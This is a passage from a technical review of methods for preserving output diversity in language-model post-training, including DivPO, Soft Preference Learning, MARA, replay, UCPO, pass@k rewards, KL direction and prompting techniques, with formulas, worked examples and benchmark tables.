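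The gain was smaller for stories. The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, measured on lists of five words that could appear in a story. The quality score for those lists was 6.4% below DPO's. When Llama turned such lists into one-paragraph stories, the stories contained 814 different words per title with DivPO at ρ = 30%, 15% more than the 708 with DPO, and quality was about 2% lower. These counts of different words don't show whether the plots became more varied.

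DivPO uses the same loss as DPO, with β set to 0.1, a common value for DPO. The difference in the persona test therefore comes from the choice of preference pairs. Preference training doesn't have to make a model's outputs less diverse if the comparisons favour rare answers.

### Controlling variety separately from the reference model

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for using one weight to control both the reward for variety and the pull towards the reference model. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight:

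J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

Here α rewards variety and β rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. Setting α = β gives the usual objective. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Suppose the reference model gives both answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first. With the usual objective and a coefficient of 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising only α lowers this to 99.9% at α = 0.2, 94% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 1, which matches the share of raters who prefer that answer.

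The optimum is also the DPO optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts like ordinary temperature, but on whole answers instead of individual tokens. The two are the same for a one-token answer, such as a multiple-choice letter.

On stories about a doctor and a relative, the team compared a Mistral model trained by this method at α/β = 2 with a DPO model sampled at temperature 1.4. Both gave more varied names and relationships than the DPO model at its normal setting, but the DPO model at temperature 1.4 produced many more non-words and code fragments. The team also reports higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model gets several attempts.

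Slocum and colleagues point out that applying a temperature to whole answers keeps them in the same order of likelihood, while applying it to each token may not. Keeping the order doesn't guarantee better text. In an invented example, one good answer has a probability of 36%, another has 34%, an acceptable one has 6%, and 40 poor ones have 0.6% each. A whole-answer temperature of 2 keeps the best answer first, but raises the combined share of the poor ones from 24% to 68%. The cleaner stories may owe more to how the training worked in practice than to this property.

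Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. Quality began to fall at higher values, possibly because the raters made mistakes that sharpening would have filtered out. The experiment supports their diagnosis that the combined weight removes variety, but it also shows that some sharpening is useful.

### Rewarding good answers that the reference model rarely gives

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward so that the optimum treats all good answers equally. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves any reward below a threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, it picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good answer y the reward

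R̄(y) = R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The optimal probability of an answer y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β). With MARA's reward R̄, π_ref(y) cancels for every good answer, so they all get the same value, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β). Suppose two correct answers each have a reward of 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 20% and 2%. The optimum of ordinary training keeps their ratio at ten to one. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the rarer answer's reward to 1.23, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

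The adjustment could become very large for long answers, because differences in log-probability add up over tokens. If a 500-token solution's log-probability is lower than the anchor's by 0.2 per token, the total difference is 100. At β = 0.1, its reward would be 11, compared with 1 for the anchor.

In one test of MARA, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to generate 1 or 2 at random and earned the same reward for either. Without MARA, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned to give both numbers almost equally often in many runs. The optimum of the ordinary training objective would have kept the starting model's proportions, so the complete loss of one number also supports the view that a small lead grows during training.

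Results on open-ended requests were mixed. The team trained Qwen3 1.7B on real user conversations and tested it on creative prompts. The last column comes from a reward model that the team didn't use in training.

| Method | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
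| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so even the larger gain over GRPO is uncertain. Neither version improved embedding diversity over GRPO. In a drug-design test, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method on both tasks, at the lower of two quality thresholds. But measures of the molecules' structural diversity stayed about the same.

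One reason may be that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of the ideas they express. Suppose a model can compare time to a river in 1,000 equally good sentences and to a thief in 10. If every sentence is equally likely, 99% of the answers will still compare time to a river.

### Practising every solution equally

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program identify each solution. When a model first finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their software stores one example of it. The model then trains on the stored examples alongside its new samples, with the extra loss

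L_replay = −(1/|B|) Σ ln π(e_c) / |e_c|, summed over the stored solutions

Here B is the set of stored solutions to that problem, e_c is the example of solution c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning on solutions the model found itself. A solution it has found once gets as much extra training as one it has found a thousand times. The method is called Re:Max when added to MaxRL and Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO.

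Solutions may disappear during training because the model stops sampling them. Replay tests this by continuing to train the model on a rare solution even when none of the new samples contain it. On ModeBench's easiest level, training Qwen2.5-0.5B with Re:Max, a replay method, instead of Dr. GRPO raised pass@8 by 90% and produced 1.9 times as many effective modes. Gains also appeared with two larger models and at two harder levels.

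The large gain in accuracy suggests that replay does more than preserve variety. It gives the model an extra training update on correct answers, which probably helps a small model that rarely finds them. To isolate the effect of replaying solutions equally, the team compared Re:Max with a version that replays them in proportion to how often the model found them. Equal replay recovered about 0.6 more solutions per graph-colouring problem and raised pass@8 on those problems by 6.6 percentage points. Across all five kinds of task, the two versions were about equally accurate. So equal replay explains part of the gain in variety, but the gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from replay itself.

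None of the other remedies tested in the same setting matched Re:Max on the five-task average for either accuracy or diversity, though d'Aliberti and colleagues ran this comparison on their own benchmark. These remedies included UCPO, which rebalances the correct answers in each group, and RLEP, which replays past successes without balancing them. Some had large gains on one kind of task but not on others. GAPO, for example, produced 2.9 times as many effective modes as its control on meal planning.

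A KL penalty was a stronger alternative to replay, but averaged over three kinds of task, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety gave lower accuracy. The penalty did better on Python and meal planning, because the starting model's outputs were already varied. It can preserve only the variety the starting model has, while replay is limited to what the model finds during training.

The team also showed a practical use for the extra solutions. They took eight answers to a problem and removed an option, such as one colour or ingredient. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. When none of the eight worked, these models needed fewer further attempts to find one that did than ordinary RLVR models, even when the team tuned the temperature.

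### Giving rare correct answers more weight

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, but not one that can tell different solutions apart. If Z is the model's accuracy on a problem, q is its distribution over the correct answers and u gives each correct answer an equal share, the objective is

ln Z − τ KL(u‖q)

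The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises an uneven split. With two correct answers, the penalty before it is multiplied by τ is 0.02 for a 60–40 split and 1.61 for a 99–1 split, and it grows without limit as the probability of one answer approaches zero.

UCPO redistributes the reward signal within each group of samples. Suppose the model gives correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 20% of the time, and a group contains A three times and B twice. GRPO gives A 60% of the reward signal for correct answers. At τ = 1, UCPO weights each sample by the inverse of its probability, so A and B each get 50%. At τ = 0.5, A gets 55%.

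The correction works only if both answers are in the group. If B doesn't appear, UCPO has nothing to increase, which may be why it did poorly with the small model on ModeBench. Like MARA, it uses the probability of the whole text, so an unusual wording of a common method also gets extra weight.

Lochab and colleagues justify giving each correct answer equal probability by considering what happens if some of those answers stop being acceptable. If a model gives four correct answers equally often and one becomes unacceptable, it keeps 75% of its success. A model that gives one answer 97% of the time would keep only 3% if that answer became unacceptable. Equal probabilities protect best against the worst case, but they aren't ideal if some answers are more useful than others.

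The table compares UCPO with other methods on the same training problems. Scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the average share of a correct solution's equations that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem.

| Method | DeepSeek 1.5B, pass@1 / pass@64 | DeepSeek 7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen2.5 7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Unique equations |
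|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 0.154 |
| Pass@k reward | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
| Less weight on easy problems | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models. It lowered pass@1 by 2 points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the other two. Its largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 13 points (four problems out of 30), for Qwen2.5 7B on AIME 2024.

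The entropy bonus is a useful control because it rewards randomness over all answers, right or wrong. It lowered the variety of equations in correct solutions, so making a model more random does not necessarily preserve its range of methods.

### Rewarding at least one success

A pass@k reward goes to a group of k answers if at least one is correct. If P is the chance that a single answer is correct, the expected reward rises with P at the rate k(1 − P)^(k−1). For k = 8, this rate is 5.6 when P is 5% and 0.06 when P is 50%. The same small gain in P therefore raises the expected reward about 90 times as much on the harder problem.

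The pass@k reward and giving less weight to easy problems both test the idea that models lose coverage because they train too much on problems they can already solve. Both methods raised pass@64 for all three models but lowered pass@1, by 5 to 7 points for the pass@k reward and 1 to 3 for the lower weights.

Neither method did much to improve the variety of equations in correct solutions, probably because the formula depends on the total chance of success and not on which correct answer the model gives. A pass@k reward can therefore help a model solve more problems without helping it keep more ways of solving each one. In the idealised model with two correct answers, the reward slows training as accuracy rises but doesn't change the split between the two answers at any given accuracy.

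### Keeping the starting model's answers in training

The direction of the KL penalty affects the ideal optimum less than many researchers expected, but it may have more effect on how training gets there. Forward KL equals, up to a constant, −Σ π_ref(y) ln π(y), the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's answers. An answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time stays in 1% of those examples, even if the current model no longer produces it. Reverse KL averages over the current model's answers, so an answer that has disappeared hardly affects an estimate made from samples.

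*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a form of rehearsal. Its method, DPH-RL, replaces reverse KL with forward KL or another divergence that discourages a model from dropping answers. The paper reports higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks. These results don't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, whose theory describes the result of perfect training and not the steps before it.

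The evidence on whether these changes hurt performance is mixed. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove, weaken or replace the usual penalty, including replacing it with forward KL, and concludes that they often make training unstable or lower pass@1. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which DPO with forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy than reverse KL. That study covered preference training, where a model that keeps its old answers also keeps ones that raters disliked.

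Rehearsing all of the starting model's answers also rehearses its mistakes. Developers can avoid this by sampling from the starting model, keeping only the correct answers and fine-tuning on them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two earlier methods, STaR and RAFT, do roughly this. With enough samples, the fine-tuning target is what Dymetman calls the filtered model. If the starting model gives correct answer A 3% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, the filtered model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%.

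This target keeps alternatives in their original proportions, so it preserves variety without making rare answers more common. It takes a lot of compute on hard problems, because only one sample in 25 is usable in this example. It is also harder to learn than a single answer. Dymetman notes that a model can collapse onto one correct answer by making one token likely at each position. To match the filtered model, it must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers diverge.

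### Choosing the mix of opinions

For contested questions, a developer can set a target for how often each view should appear and train the model to match it. Ziaei's experiment showed that rewarding each answer for its popularity doesn't work, so training has to compare a whole set of answers with the target. If the target is 60–40, ten answers that all take the majority view should score worse than a 6–4 split.

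Supervised fine-tuning on people's answers is a simple way to do this, and Skobelev and colleagues showed that it can bring a model's diversity close to that of survey respondents. When α = 1, Slocum and colleagues' objective does the same for preference data, except that it also pulls the model toward the reference model, more strongly as β increases. Suppose raters split evenly between two views but the reference model gives one of them 90% of the time. The trained model would give that view about 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and 90% of the time at β = 1.

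Slocum and colleagues use the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people want a higher minimum wage, 20% better access to education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They suggest that a model should reflect this range. But the figures would differ between countries and over time, and someone has to choose which survey to use. If the developer uses preference data, the raters it hired set the target, whether or not they resemble the model's users. Giving every view an equal share would still require the developer to decide which views to include, and a fringe position could appear as often as a widely held one.

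Giving each view in proportion to its share suits a simulated survey better than advice, because a person who asks once would get one view at random and might not learn that others exist. It also doesn't guarantee steerability, since a model could give each view at the right rate but fail to adopt a particular one on request.

### Raising the temperature and mixing models

Raising the temperature is the easiest change to make at run time, and it works best when answers are short. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that it could reveal more solutions but sometimes lowered accuracy. In the persona task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues found that changing the temperature in this task sharply lowered quality.

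Mixing answers from different models can increase diversity if the models have settled on different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two independent models together covered more solutions than either alone. Mixing is likely to help less with requests such as "Name a tree", which nearly all models answer with "oak".

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt to ask for several responses with a probability for each. A user who wants one joke asks for five, and then picks one or has software draw one. The rationale is that even a collapsed model has to produce something different for each item. For example, a model that typically answers "oak" when asked for one tree would not typically repeat "oak" five times when asked for five.

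The names test by Kirsten and colleagues supports the idea, since repeated requests for a different person in one conversation greatly increased variety.

A model asked for a list can still collapse onto one list and return the same five trees every time. Writing a list of long stories also takes more compute than writing one story. The probabilities are text that the model writes, so they may not match how often people, or the model itself, would give each answer.

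### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* showed that a model may state a distribution correctly and still be unable to follow it. Even a collapsed model can state well that an event has a 30% chance, because it can write the same sentence every time. To sample the event, it has to give the corresponding token a probability of 30%. Each call is separate, so the model can't check its earlier answers and correct the balance. If post-training has pushed its token probabilities close to 0 or 1, a correct description in the prompt may change which answer is likely without making the choice any less certain.

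The same gap would explain why Ni and colleagues got better estimates of human disagreement by asking models for percentages than by sampling and counting. It also suggests having the model write the probabilities and using ordinary software to sample from them. The samples would then follow a stated 30–70 split, though any error in the stated probabilities would remain.

Language models' failure to sample varied outputs is at least partly a result of how developers train them. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two numbers, a small model learned to produce both almost equally often when the training objective favored doing so. With ordinary rewards on the same task, nearly every run settled on a single number.

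### Variety in structured data

Developers often ask for answers in a fixed format that other software can read, for example when generating test data or simulated users. Repetition is a particular problem in these uses because the same name or city can end up in thousands of records. GPT-4o generated 10,000 personas that were all valid JSON but contained only about 255 first names, 74 cities and 38 jobs.

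Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO model shows that training a model to follow a format can make its content less varied. The reward depended only on whether each answer was valid JSON and did not compare names across answers. After DPO, Llama's valid answers increased from 4,551 to 9,999, but the number of different names in them fell from about 1,390 to about 1,160.

This comparison can't show how much the format restricts a model, because the experiment didn't include the same personas in plain prose. But DivPO produced about 5,200 names with almost perfect formatting, so a model can follow the format and still vary the content. A developer who can't retrain the model could use ordinary software to draw the names, cities and jobs from a list, and ask the model only to fill in the rest.

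### Why a new prompt can work when more samples don't

These prompts can succeed where resampling fails because they change the distribution the model samples from. Resampling draws again from the same distribution, so an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in 512 attempts. Under a new prompt, the same answer may be common. For example, Gemini 3 Flash went from naming one physicist to naming 97 when each request ruled out the earlier names. GPT-5.6 Sol gave only about two different colourings per graph on average, even after 512 attempts, but that test used resampling, so it doesn't rule out repairing collapse at run time with a different prompt.

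On reasoning problems, too, training can make answers hard to reach without removing the model's ability to produce them. Zhou and Li's model could often finish a number puzzle when given a first step that it no longer chose by itself, and blending in weights from an earlier checkpoint brought back some solutions.

Changing the prompt recovers diversity only if the user knows what to exclude or where to start, and the model can produce the alternative correctly. A model can easily list physicists, but if told to avoid the usual proof of a theorem, it may write a wrong one. Most users will also keep sending the ordinary prompt and getting the usual answer unless the developer changes the default, either through training or through instructions added to every request.
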